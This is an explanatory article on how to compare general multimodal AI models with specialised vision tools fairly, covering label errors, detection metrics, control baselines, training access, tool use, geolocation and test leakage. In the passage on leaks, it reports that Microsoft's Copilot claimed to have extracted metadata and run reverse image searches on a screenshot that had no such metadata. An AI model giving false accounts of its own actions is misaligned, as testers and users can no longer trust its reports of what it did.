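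An expert had earlier relabelled ImageNet's photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, and found that nearly all the "black-footed ferrets", an endangered wild species, were domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues scored their models on the 159 photographs that had a valid label after relabelling. The original labels were correct for only 70% of these. When the expert's labels replaced the originals, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. GPT-4o, the general model, went from 9 points behind to 4 points ahead. With so few photographs, the 4-point lead could be chance, but GPT-4o's 20-point gain is too large to dismiss as chance.

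The same thing could happen with mushrooms. Suppose Danish volunteers and the experts who check their records often confuse two species of webcap. The mistake would be in the labels of both the photographs that trained the BEiT classifier and the ones that tested it, so BEiT would get credit for repeating it, and a general model that named the mushroom correctly would be marked wrong. Picek and colleagues' test set with DNA-based labels helps guard against this.

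### One species, several names

A correct answer may not match even a correct label, because species' scientific names change. According to *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025), a name can fall out of use and become a synonym when taxonomists find an older valid name, or when they reclassify the species because of new evidence about its relatives.

General models have learned from texts of many periods, so they use both old and new names. In Quesma's chats, one model wrote "*Neolentinus lepideus* (formerly *Lentinus lepideus*)" and another gave the shaggy parasol as both *Chlorophyllum rhacodes* and *Macrolepiota rhacodes*. Quesma accepted "*Clitocybe rivulosa* / *C. dealbata*" as a correct name for the fool's funnel. A program that compared names letter by letter would reject an answer that used a different synonym from the answer key. Synonyms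 can also use up guesses, since a model that lists one species under two names has only three of its five guesses left for other species. A classifier has neither problem because it can only give names from the test's own list, so careless matching puts only the general model at a disadvantage.

Rayeed and colleagues handled species with more than one scientific name in Bio-VQA by using the reference list of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which records the synonyms of each accepted name. They report a strict score and a more lenient one that accepts either *Puma concolor* or *Felis concolor* for a cougar. Common names needed work too, because some labels were in Swedish, Danish or Norwegian, and a correct English name would have been marked wrong. A list of synonyms is not enough when taxonomists split one species into two, because the old name may refer to either, and only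 an expert or a DNA test can determine which one the photograph shows.

Names also affect specialised tools that match pictures to text. BioCLIP-2 places each candidate name in a sentence such as "a photo of a cougar", turns the sentence into a vector and picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Naming Accuracy*, gave it common names and then scientific names for the same 154 categories of camera-trap picture. Its accuracy was almost identical, at 34.97% and 34.94%, but it chose a different category for 52.9% of the pictures. That figure is made up of 7.2% where only the common name led to the right answer, 7.2% where only the scientific name did, and 38.5% where both answers were wrong.

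The sentence around the name also affects the score. Li and Zhang compared BioCLIP-2 with a larger successor, BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, using different sets of four sentences. The successor got 43.0% right with one set and 39.6% with another. When only the sentence changed, the successor changed its answer far less often than BioCLIP-2 with the first set, but more often with the second. Both sets used only ordinary phrases such as "this is a photo of" and "a photo that depicts".

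## How can systems with different outputs and training be compared?

In the ImageNet tests, both kinds of system only had to name the main thing in a picture. Some jobs also require a location, as when a forager photographs a full basket and wants to know which of the mushrooms is deadly. A detector, a specialised tool for finding objects, can draw a labelled box around each mushroom. A general model normally answers in text, so a tester has to convert one kind of output into the other, which can lower the score. Training also makes the comparison difficult, because usually only the detector has learned from labelled pictures like those in the test.

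### From text to boxes

Testers score a box by how well it overlaps the box that a person drew around the same object. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover to get the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. To calculate average precision (AP), a program ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence and works down the list, measuring what share of them are right as it finds more of the objects. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes, AP50 counts a box as right if its IoU is at least 0.5, and AP75 requires 0.75. Plain AP averages the results for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025).

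The simplest way to get a box from a general model is to ask for the box's coordinates, but GPT-4o scored only 17.7 on AP50 when asked this way. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss university EPFL noticed that the models were much better at recognising what a picture shows than at giving positions. They therefore split detection into many small questions about what is in a picture, a technique called prompt chaining.

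Suppose a photograph measures 900 by 900 pixels and contains one mushroom, which extends from pixel 350 to 550 across and from 400 to 690 down. The model first lists the objects it sees. The program then cuts the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and asks the model whether each square contains any part of the mushroom. If the model correctly answers yes for only the middle square and the one below it, the program discards the other seven and keeps a strip 300 pixels wide and 600 tall.

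The program then divides this strip into nine cells and asks the model again. The bottom row is empty, so the strip shrinks to 300 by 400 pixels. In the next round, every row and column contains some of the mushroom, so the grid cannot shrink the strip further. The IoU is 0.48, too low even for AP50. The program switches to a finer grid with thin cells along the edges, which trims the empty margins. If those cells are a tenth of the crop's width and height, the final box is 240 by 324 pixels and its IoU is just under 0.75. The model has answered every question correctly, but the box counts as right for AP50 and wrong for AP75.

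Ramachandran and colleagues used a similar method for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. A program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into patches, and the model names each patch after seeing it at three scales, from a close crop to the whole picture. On 100 images, GPT-4o scored 41.7 with this method and 25.8 when it was asked to name patches marked on the full picture.

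### Four controls

A low score from this procedure could mean that the model sees poorly or that the procedure is clumsy. Ramachandran and colleagues separated these causes with control baselines, extra runs that each isolate one cause of a difference.

The plain specialist shows what a purpose-built detector achieves without restrictions. The specialist under the same chain goes through the same zooming and keeps only the grid cells that touch its original box, so the drop in its score measures how much the procedure lowers accuracy. The oracle answers every question in the chain correctly, which shows what a model that made no visual mistakes would score. The blind guess comes from a model that gets a blank image and must guess which objects are present and where, which shows how much it can score from general knowledge alone.

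The table gives the results on about 1,700 COCO images, none of which contains two objects of the same kind.

| System | AP50 | AP75 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR (specialist) | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.2 |
| Co-DETR under the chain | 90.1 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| DETR (older specialist) | 73.3 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| DETR under the chain | 72.3 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| 4M-21 (multi-task vision model) | 59.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
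| 4M-21 under the chain | 55.5 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.8 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.6 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 31.9 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Oracle, with GPT-4o's list of objects | 75.4 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Oracle, with the true list of objects | 92.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
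| Blind guess | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

On plain AP, GPT-4o is 48 points behind Co-DETR. Co-DETR loses 29 points when it is run through the chain, so the chain accounts for about 60% of the gap. On AP50, the chain lowers Co-DETR's score by only one point, and GPT-4o is still about 30 points behind, so that gap must come from GPT-4o's own mistakes.

The two oracles show where GPT-4o makes those mistakes. With perfect zooming, it would score 75.4 on AP50 using its own list of objects and 92.2 using the true list. It therefore loses about 17 points in naming what is in the picture and another 15 in locating it.

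The controls also let a tester put a score on a scale where a blind guess is 0 and the specialist is 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{blind guess}}{\text{specialist} - \text{blind guess}}$$

Because a blind guess scores practically zero, GPT-4o's normalised AP is 31.9 / 80.2 = 0.40 against the plain specialist and 31.9 / 51.5 = 0.62 against the specialist under the chain. Both ratios are correct, but only 0.62 compares systems that worked under the same restrictions.

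Subtracting the blind guess matters more when a blind guess scores well. Ramachandran and colleagues also had the models estimate how far away each part of an indoor scene was. One score was the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. GPT-4o got 0.461, the specialist Omnidata got 0.768 and the blind guess got 0.375, partly because ceilings tend to be far away and at the top of the image. Without the subtraction, GPT-4o reaches 60% of the specialist's score. Subtracting the blind guess from both scores lowers that to 0.086 / 0.393, or 22%.

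The chain has a weakness that these controls do not catch, which is that it helps some general models and harms others. Here are AP50 scores for the same models with the chain and with a direct request for coordinates:

| Model | Direct request | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.1 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.1 | 39.8 |

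GPT-4o leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 21 points with the prompt chain and trails it by 37 with direct requests. If each model uses the method that suits it better, GPT-4o leads by about 5 points. That seems the fairest comparison, provided the tester uses separate images to choose each model's method, as Ramachandran and colleagues did to choose their prompt wording.

The same controls would improve tests that only ask for a name. If Tam and colleagues had put their classifier's rankings through the same three rounds of questions as their general models, the drop in its score would have shown how much of the gap between the systems came from the procedure.

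### What a model gets right without the picture

A model that guesses without seeing the picture can score well when the answer is a few words, but it scores almost nothing in detection because it is hard to draw an accurate box around an unseen object. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about pictures, then repeated the test with the pictures withheld or replaced by plain grey images. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the pictures and from 49% to 60% without them. GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the pictures and 54.3% without, a difference of about 34 points.

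Writing questions carefully can lower the blind score. The models tested in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it, so most of their correct answers depended on the picture.

Pooling several models makes a test look easier to guess than it is. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions, but five models have five chances to guess right. Blind scores, measured without the image, can also be too low. In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions, so its blind score is a poor measure of what it could have guessed. The EPFL prompts avoided this problem by pressing the model for a guess. The Polish benchmark described in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026)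 uses another control, keeping the picture and the answer options but removing the question. A model that still picks the right option may be relying on clues in the options themselves.

A model that couldn't see the photographs would score low on Quesma's mushroom test. No species has more than about 20 of the 1,040 photographs, so a model that always gave the same first answer would be right at most 2% of the time, and one that always listed the same five species would include the right one at most 10% of the time. Models are more likely to succeed without using the image when the prompt contains other clues. Tam and colleagues told the models where and when each fungus grew and on what material. Sending the same prompts with a blank image would show how many fungi the models could name from those details alone.

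### How newer models do

The EPFL models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can draw boxes when simply asked. In Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), each model gets a picture and a list of labels and must return coordinates. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort scored 85.1% on AP50 and 73.3% on AP75, while GPT-6.1 Terra at low effort scored 84.7% and 67.6%. Each figure is the average of three runs.

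These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 60.6 because the pictures are different. But the drop from AP50 to AP75 suggests that the newer models' boxes are much tighter. Gemini 4 Argon's score under the stricter AP75 rule was 86% of its AP50 score, compared with 53% for GPT-4o under the chain and 94% for Co-DETR without it.

The ranking includes no detector trained on the benchmark's categories, so it can't show how far the general models are from a specialised tool. Roboflow itself recommends such a detector, RF-DETR, for anyone who needs precise boxes for a fixed set of objects. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the model is the first real-time detector to exceed 60 AP on COCO, but COCO is again a different set of pictures from the benchmark.

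The list of labels given to a model can shift its detection score. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) found in *Roboflow100-VL* that the published score of Qwen2.5-VL on a popular detection benchmark came from prompts that named only the objects present in each picture. Detectors normally get the full list of categories and have to work out which are absent. The shorter list greatly reduces false alarms because the model is not asked to look for absent objects.

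Detectors and general models also differ in how they report confidence. AP depends on ranking boxes by confidence, but general models do not give a confidence for each box by default. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) therefore calls AP unsuitable for them. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the model for a confidence per box raised its accuracy without extra computation, although the confidences were sometimes unreliable. A tester who skips this step understates what the general model can do.

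Segmentation remains harder. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in November on 54 visual tasks, such as tracing cells under a microscope. Each model could look at the image as often as its time allowed, but it had to write a program that drew the answer, and the program couldn't access the image. This stopped models from handing the work to ordinary image-processing software. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2. Every model did better on the coarse parts of a task, such as finding the right objects, than on getting the pixels right.

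Tang and colleagues also ran specialised programs on the same tasks. A network built for retinal images scored 97.5, against 18.8 for the best general model, but on some other tasks the general models came close to the specialist, scoring 57.4 against 60.3 in one case. The retinal network read the pixels directly, while the general models had to describe thin, branching shapes in code. Some of the 79-point gap may come from the requirement to draw in code, and testing a specialist under the same requirement would measure how much. Most tasks also have only one test input, so a single unrepresentative image can decide a comparison.

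Models that generate images can answer with a picture instead of text. When Ramachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o to return a photograph with one object painted red, it scored 28.1, against 59.1 through the chain, partly because the new picture did not line up with the original. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little extra training in painting such answers in exact colours, which a program can convert back into labels. The resulting model scored 69.9 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, against 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialised segmentation model. Neither had trained on Cityscapes. A third system, which had, scored 84.2.

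*SAM 3* (2025) handles mismatched outputs in another way. Some of the systems it compares can only draw boxes, so it uses an earlier version of SAM to turn each box into an outline. One of its test sets has three separate human annotations for every item, which allows an estimate of how well a person would score. The EPFL study has no such human baseline.

### When one side has trained for the test

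On Cityscapes, the image generator beat one specialised tool by 5 points and lost to another by 14. Unlike the first, the second tool had been trained on the same kind of pictures as those in the test. Whether that is an unfair advantage depends on what the tester wants to know.

Someone who needs a tool today wants to know which available system is best. Training is part of what makes a system good, so the tester should let each system use everything it has. A developer with a few hundred labelled photographs wants to know which kind of system makes better use of them, so both should get the same examples. Someone who photographs all sorts of things wants a system that works without preparation, so neither should get examples from the task.

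Frontier models and specialised detectors can be compared on images that neither has trained on. For unusual images, such as X-rays and aerial photographs, the result of this comparison changed within a year. In 2025, Robicheaux and colleagues found that detectors that accept any category name beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL. In March 2026, Gare and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 of the same 100 image collections. Given only the category names, Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 AP and the best specialist, LLMDet, scored 17.2. Both scores are low, and anyone with labelled pictures of the categories would do better to train a detector on them.

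One way is to give both kinds of system the same labelled examples. *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) does this with NeWT, a set of 164 yes-or-no tasks about wildlife photographs, on subjects such as species, age and health. Each system was given between 0 and 300 examples, and then all that were available. The general models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, got the examples in their prompts. Image encoders such as DINOv2 were each combined with a support vector machine, a simple program that learns a boundary between two groups of vectors.

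The general models won easily with no examples, because the support vector machine could only guess. They gained quickly from the first one to three examples but stopped improving after 10 to 30. The encoders kept improving as far as the data went, and were ahead from 10 examples onwards. A tester who stopped at three examples and one who went on to 300 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. Ten times as many labelled photographs consistently helped the encoders more than ten times as much computation per image.

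The study trained the support vector machine on the example photographs but gave the same photographs to the general models only in the prompt, without retraining the models. Most people would use a frontier model this way, since they can't retrain it themselves, but it may not suit general models well. In detection tests by Gare and colleagues, adding example pictures to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-VL 8B from 11.4 to 7.0 and raised Gemini 3 Pro's only from 23.0 to 23.9. A method that revised the written instructions based on the model's mistakes on those pictures raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to 26.4. Stevens and colleagues also tested models that several generations have since replaced, so the accuracy of newer ones may level off later as examples are added.

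Adapting a general model by training it gives different results. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with versions trained on medical images and text, including Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. The medical versions are not specialised tools in the strict sense, since each can handle many medical tasks.

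For diagnosis, the researchers adapted models with a linear probe, the simple classifier on top of an unchanged encoder that Yu and colleagues used to test what information encoders capture. For questions about medical images, they fine-tuned only a small part of each model. The table shows the general models' lead over the medical ones in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The diagnosis score is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

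| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Both off the shelf | −4 (−11 to +3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| General model adapted, medical model off the shelf | +18 (+5 to +31) | +9 (+3 to +14) |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image that were new to the medical model | +5 (−1 to +11) | +6 (0 to +11) |

Without extra training, the medical models were better at answering questions and probably slightly better at diagnosis, though the difference in diagnosis could be chance. After a little training, the general models were ahead, and by a wider margin. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, their average AUROC rose from 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 84.5%, close to that of the best medical model.

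The 18-point lead doesn't show that general models are better at diagnosis, because only the general side had trained on the task. It is useful to a hospital that has labelled images and must choose between adapting a general model and using a medical one without adaptation. The adaptation may also need more data than "light" suggests, since CheXpert's training set has 223,414 X-rays. Only the last row gives both sides the same training, and it covers images outside the medical models' specialism, where their earlier training should help least. A stronger test would adapt both kinds of model and compare them on images within that specialism.

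Some of the individual results are also unreliable. On PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, the adapted general models averaged 77.9% and the best unadapted medical model scored 75.9%, but the test set has only 56 images, too few to tell whether that difference is real.

None of the medical comparisons shows which available system is best, because nearly all the models were small enough for the researchers to retrain. OpenAI's much larger o3, used without adaptation, beat all the adapted general models on the hardest set of questions. A hospital that can use either a large unadapted model or a smaller adapted one should test both.

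Quesma's photographs could serve all three purposes if the tester changed what each side received:

| What the tester wants to know | General model | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which available system is best? | The strongest model, with the prompt that works best on separate photographs | BEiT, trained on all the Danish records up to the end of 2021 |
| Which makes better use of a few examples? | Ten labelled photographs of each of the 55 species in the prompt | An encoder and a simple classifier trained on the same 550 photographs |
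| Which works without preparation? | The list of 55 names and no examples | BioCLIP-2, with the same list and no examples |

The last of these is the hardest to make fair, since either system may already have met these photographs in its training.

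## What changes when one side has search, tools or extra information?

Tool access covers everything a system may use besides the image and its own weights. At the extreme, a system with web access can find a test photograph and its label online during the test. There are roughly six levels of tool access, and a score means something different at each one.

| Level | What the system may use | What the score measures |
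|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image only | What the system can see in one picture and name from its weights |
| 2 | Cropping, zooming and code | The same, plus how well it inspects the picture |
| 3 | Location, date and more photographs | How well it combines the picture with the circumstances |
| 4 | Web search and reverse image search | How well it finds and judges evidence, and how much of the answer is already online |
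| 5 | A specialist classifier it can call | How well the two work together |
| 6 | The full consumer product | What a user gets that day, from parts the tester may not be able to identify |

The order is rough, because a tester can grant web search without giving the location. Quesma's main mushroom test was at level 1. Someone who uploads a mushroom photograph to iNaturalist from a phone is usually at level 3, because the phone adds the date and place unless the privacy settings prevent it. The website doesn't add them automatically, so the same photograph can get different suggestions there.

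### Cropping, code and specialist programs

Cropping lets a general model look again at part of a photograph in more detail. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a shared set of visual tools adds. Its test covers charts, tables, screenshots, rebuilding web pages from pictures, and visual search (finding small details in an image).

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
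|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 49.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.0 | 23.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.6 by almost 9 points without tools but by only 1.4 with them. Kimi would lead by almost 6 points if it alone had tools. The two smallest models did slightly worse with tools than without.

About half of the gain that GPT-5.5 and Kimi got from tools came on the visual search questions, which are the most like looking for a ring on a mushroom's stem. On those questions, tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 27.7 to 46.2 and Kimi's from 13.8 to 49.8. The gains on charts and tables are probably inflated, because Xiang and colleagues kept only the chart and table questions on which tools had clearly helped at least one of three strong models. They did not filter the visual search questions this way.

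They also found that strong models often call a tool on questions they would have answered correctly without it. A log full of crops therefore doesn't show that cropping helped. To find out, the tester has to run the same question again without the tool.

Some tools contribute much more to the answer than a crop does. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model tools that included a specialist counting program. On the counting test FSC-147, its average error fell from 44.7 objects per picture to 11.6. The model had also trained on thousands of extra questions, some about counting, so the improvement reflects both the counter and the training. Running the counter alone on the same pictures would show how much the general model contributed.

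In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of training from that of tools. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use four visual tools, including zooming and object detection, and another in a similar way without tools. On CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth and spatial relations, the original model scored 74.4, the copy without tools 83.3 and the copy with tools 84.2. Nearly all of the 9.8-point gain therefore came from the training. On part of BLINK, another test of perception, both copies scored lower than the original model's 80.4, with 75.9 for the copy without tools and 73.6 for the copy with them.

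*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports much the same for cropping and zooming. Most of the improvement came from gains in the model's own ability, and training in tool use mainly made the tool less harmful. A crop can do harm by missing the target. Mao, Sun and colleagues saw this in a small model trained on a stronger model's examples, because it had learned to crop without learning to locate what it was looking for.

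### Location can help or mislead

Location usually makes iNaturalist's first suggestion more accurate, but *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* tested its effect on plants that nobody expects to find in the area. The researchers used 402 photographs of seven invasive species that are absent from Canada or very rare there. They uploaded each one to iNaturalist with no location, with the location set to Ontario, and with it set to Ottawa, and recorded the first suggestion each time.

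| Location given | All seven species: wrong | Black-grass: wrong | Kudzu: wrong | Silverleaf nightshade: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 402 (13%) | 14.0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Ontario | 253 of 402 (63%) | 89.0% | 67.4% | 17.5% |
| Ottawa | 377 of 402 (94%) | 100% | 100% | 67.5% |

All three rows used the same photographs and image model, and only the location changed. iNaturalist's Geomodel can cause an invasive plant to rank below common local plants even when the picture shows it clearly.

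One of the researchers noticed that most of iNaturalist's suggestions were accurate once users asked it to include species not expected nearby. For 61 plants well established around Ottawa, the location setting made no significant difference.

The study shows much less about Pl@ntNet, which accepted only broad regions, such as Canada or the whole world. The researchers could not upload photos of the invasive plants because of the app's requirements, so it is unclear whether Pl@ntNet would miss the same plants.

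Location data can help identify mushrooms that are established in a region, but it can hinder identification of new arrivals. Quesma notes that foreign foragers often pick a mushroom that looks like an edible one from home because they don't know the deadly local species. An app that knows the location would rank the local species higher. The same weighting would rank a poisonous species lower if it had only recently arrived in the region.

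Telling general models that a photograph came from Denmark did not help in Quesma's test. One likely reason is that many of their errors named species that also grow in Denmark, such as mistaking a hornbeam bolete for a brown birch bolete, so the hint could not rule them out. The hint should have prevented the models from choosing North American species, as they sometimes did when they mistook a death cap for an eastern destroying angel. A general model also has to remember what grows where, while iNaturalist has a separate model trained to predict it.

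### Where was this photograph taken?

The effects of access to search, tools or extra information are especially clear in geolocation, which means working out where a photograph was taken. According to *Thinking with Map* (2026), models trained for this task have traditionally either searched a database for similar pictures with known locations or divided the Earth into cells and classified the photograph into one of them. A general model can instead reason from road markings, plants and shop signs, and use a map or a search engine if it has one.

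Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested general models in an offline copy of Google Street View. The models could turn, zoom and move along the street, and had 40 steps before they had to answer. One part of the test used 42 rounds from the finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from Street View. The researchers scored a guess *d* kilometres from the right place as

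$$S(d) = 5000\, e^{-10d/D}, \quad D \approx 14{,}917 \text{ km}$$

A guess 100 km away earns 4,676 points, and one 1,000 km away earns 2,558. The researchers then removed the ability to move in one run and added web search in another. These are the average scores on the 42 rounds:

| Model | Turn and zoom only | Also move | Also move and search the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,646 | 4,352 | 4,551 |
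| GPT-5.5 | 4,100 | 3,815 | 2,388 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,939 | 1,698 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,668 | 2,016 | 3,999 |

Depending on the test condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash either came close behind GPT-5.5 or spent its steps searching and never gave a usable answer. Kimi K2.5 gained from search mostly because it declined to answer less often. Across this set and a second one, it declined in 47 of 122 rounds without search and only 4 with it. Search helped seven of the 13 models on the championship rounds and four on the second set. Some scores fell because of the 40-step limit as well as the tools, since doubling the limit to 80 raised GPT-5.5's score with movement to 4,407.

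The human players had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had 40 steps and had to write coordinates without a map. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of about 70 km, compared with 207 km for Claude Opus 4.8. Using the better of two guesses gives a higher score than a single expert would get. This and the different conditions make it hard to say how far the best model is from a single expert.

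Search can also mislead a model that would otherwise be right. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, asked models to choose the country of a street scene from four options, mostly neighbouring countries. GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2% when it could search the web. In one example, it identified the country correctly from the trees and fencing style without search, but with search it overlooked both and answered wrongly. Qian and colleagues suggest that such pictures contain too little to search for.

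Search helped more in a harder task, where models had to name a street or town from more detailed pictures. The average score rose from 72.2 to 76.9 on pictures from YouTube videos and from 21.4 to 22.8 on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili. But all these pictures came from public videos that explain how to find the location and then reveal it, so a search that reached the video could have supplied the answer. We can't tell from the scores alone how often that happened.

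### Chatbots against visual search

Neither of these studies ran a trained geolocator on the same pictures. The nearest comparison with a specialised tool comes from Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, which tested chatbots against Google Lens on its own holiday photographs. In June 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, but Google Lens beat most of the other models. By August Google's AI Mode came first and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GIJN's reprint of Bellingcat's follow-up article.

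The follow-up used only 20 photographs, each scored from 0 to 10, so small differences in score mean little. Still, the results show why a product's score shouldn't be credited to its underlying model. AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's Deep Research feature. AI Mode was also the only system to place a hotel and Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, while two of OpenAI's newest options put them in France. By then, OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high, the winner of the June test, from ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models in the follow-up.

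Visual search works best when the photograph itself is online. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a test of seven chatbots on ten published news photographs. The chatbots had to give the place, date and photographer, which a fact-checker could find fairly quickly with a reverse image search, a tool that looks for copies of a picture. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right.

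Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description. One mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Grok saw a "Venice Beach" shirt in a picture of floods in Valencia and answered Venice. GPT-5 sometimes found pages containing the exact photograph and did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully right. "Web search" can therefore mean searching for text or matching pictures, and a tester needs to record which one a system used.

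### When the answer leaks

A photograph's file can reveal the answer even without a search. If a tester names a picture "amanita_phalloides_042.jpg", a model that can run code may read the file name, as well as metadata such as the time and GPS coordinates. Willison (2025) quotes a model that, while guessing a location, began to consider whether the file's GPS information was false or out of date. Qian and colleagues removed the metadata from their pictures, and GIJN reports that Bellingcat did the same in an earlier test of the chatbots Bing and Bard. A tester can prevent both leaks by removing each photograph's metadata and renaming the file with a random number.

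A tester needs a log of a model's tool calls to know what it did, because the model's own account is unreliable. Microsoft's Copilot told the Tow Center, which ran the news photograph test, that it had extracted metadata from a picture and run several reverse image searches, but the picture was a screenshot with no such metadata.

Leaks through live search are harder to prevent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied them in six sets of written medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They distinguish between a search that finds pages about the test, one that finds the question or its source, and one that finds the question together with its answer. Only the last consistently helped. On exam questions from the MedQA set, the agent they studied most closely was right 7.7% of the time just before it found the answer and 89.7% just after.

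On another set, MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Search raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. Excluding the leaked questions lowers the accuracy with search to about 85%, so most of the gain seems genuine, although the leaked questions may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the sets they studied.

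A leak can also occur without changing the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The search company Valyu's agent had no leaks on the same questions, probably because it searches selected medical sources. But its leak rate was 78% on questions written from articles in PubMed, one of those sources. Restricting search to trusted sites doesn't prevent leaks if the test questions came from one of them.

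These were text questions, but search can also leak the answers to photograph questions. A model can fairly use search to find another picture of a death cap on a field guide's website, but the answer has leaked if it finds the test photograph itself on a page with the expert's identification. Quesma's photographs and their labels are public, so a new run with search would risk such leaks. Bellingcat dropped five photographs from its second test because it had printed them in its first article.

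The safest solution is to let every system search only a saved copy of field guides and other websites, with the test photographs removed. GeoGuesser Bench is stricter and, except in its web search experiment, gives models only saved Street View pictures and no search. If the test needs the live web, the tester can log every page a system visits and score the photographs with leaks separately.

### Letting a classifier propose and a general model choose

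General models and specialised tools can work together. In *Surely Large Multimodal Models (Don't) Excel in Visual Species Recognition?*, Liu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained species classifiers on only a few labelled photographs per species. These classifiers clearly beat general models working alone. The researchers then gave a general model each photograph with the classifier's top guesses, its confidence in each, and a few example pictures, and asked it to rank the guesses. Across five sets of species photographs, this combination was 6.4 points more accurate than earlier methods for learning from few examples.

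That figure compares the hybrid with earlier methods, so it doesn't isolate what the general model added. The result still suggests that general models can use fine details when the choice is narrow. It fits the finding by He and colleagues that a small model improved when it learned to compare candidates.

A hybrid like this can only be right if the correct name is among the classifier's guesses. Its accuracy is

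$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{right name is listed}) \times P(\text{general model picks it} \mid \text{it is listed})$$

BEiT, the best of the classifiers trained on Danish fungi, ranks the right species first for 75.3% of photographs and in its top three for 86.7%. A general model choosing among those three could therefore be right for at most 86.7% of photographs. To match BEiT alone, it would have to choose correctly in 75.3 / 86.7 = 87% of the cases where the right species is listed. If it managed 80%, the combined system would score 69%, worse than BEiT alone. This is harder than ordinary multiple choice because the wrong options are species that BEiT also ranked highly. Showing the general model BEiT's confidence should help, because it can then keep BEiT's first guess when that confidence is high.

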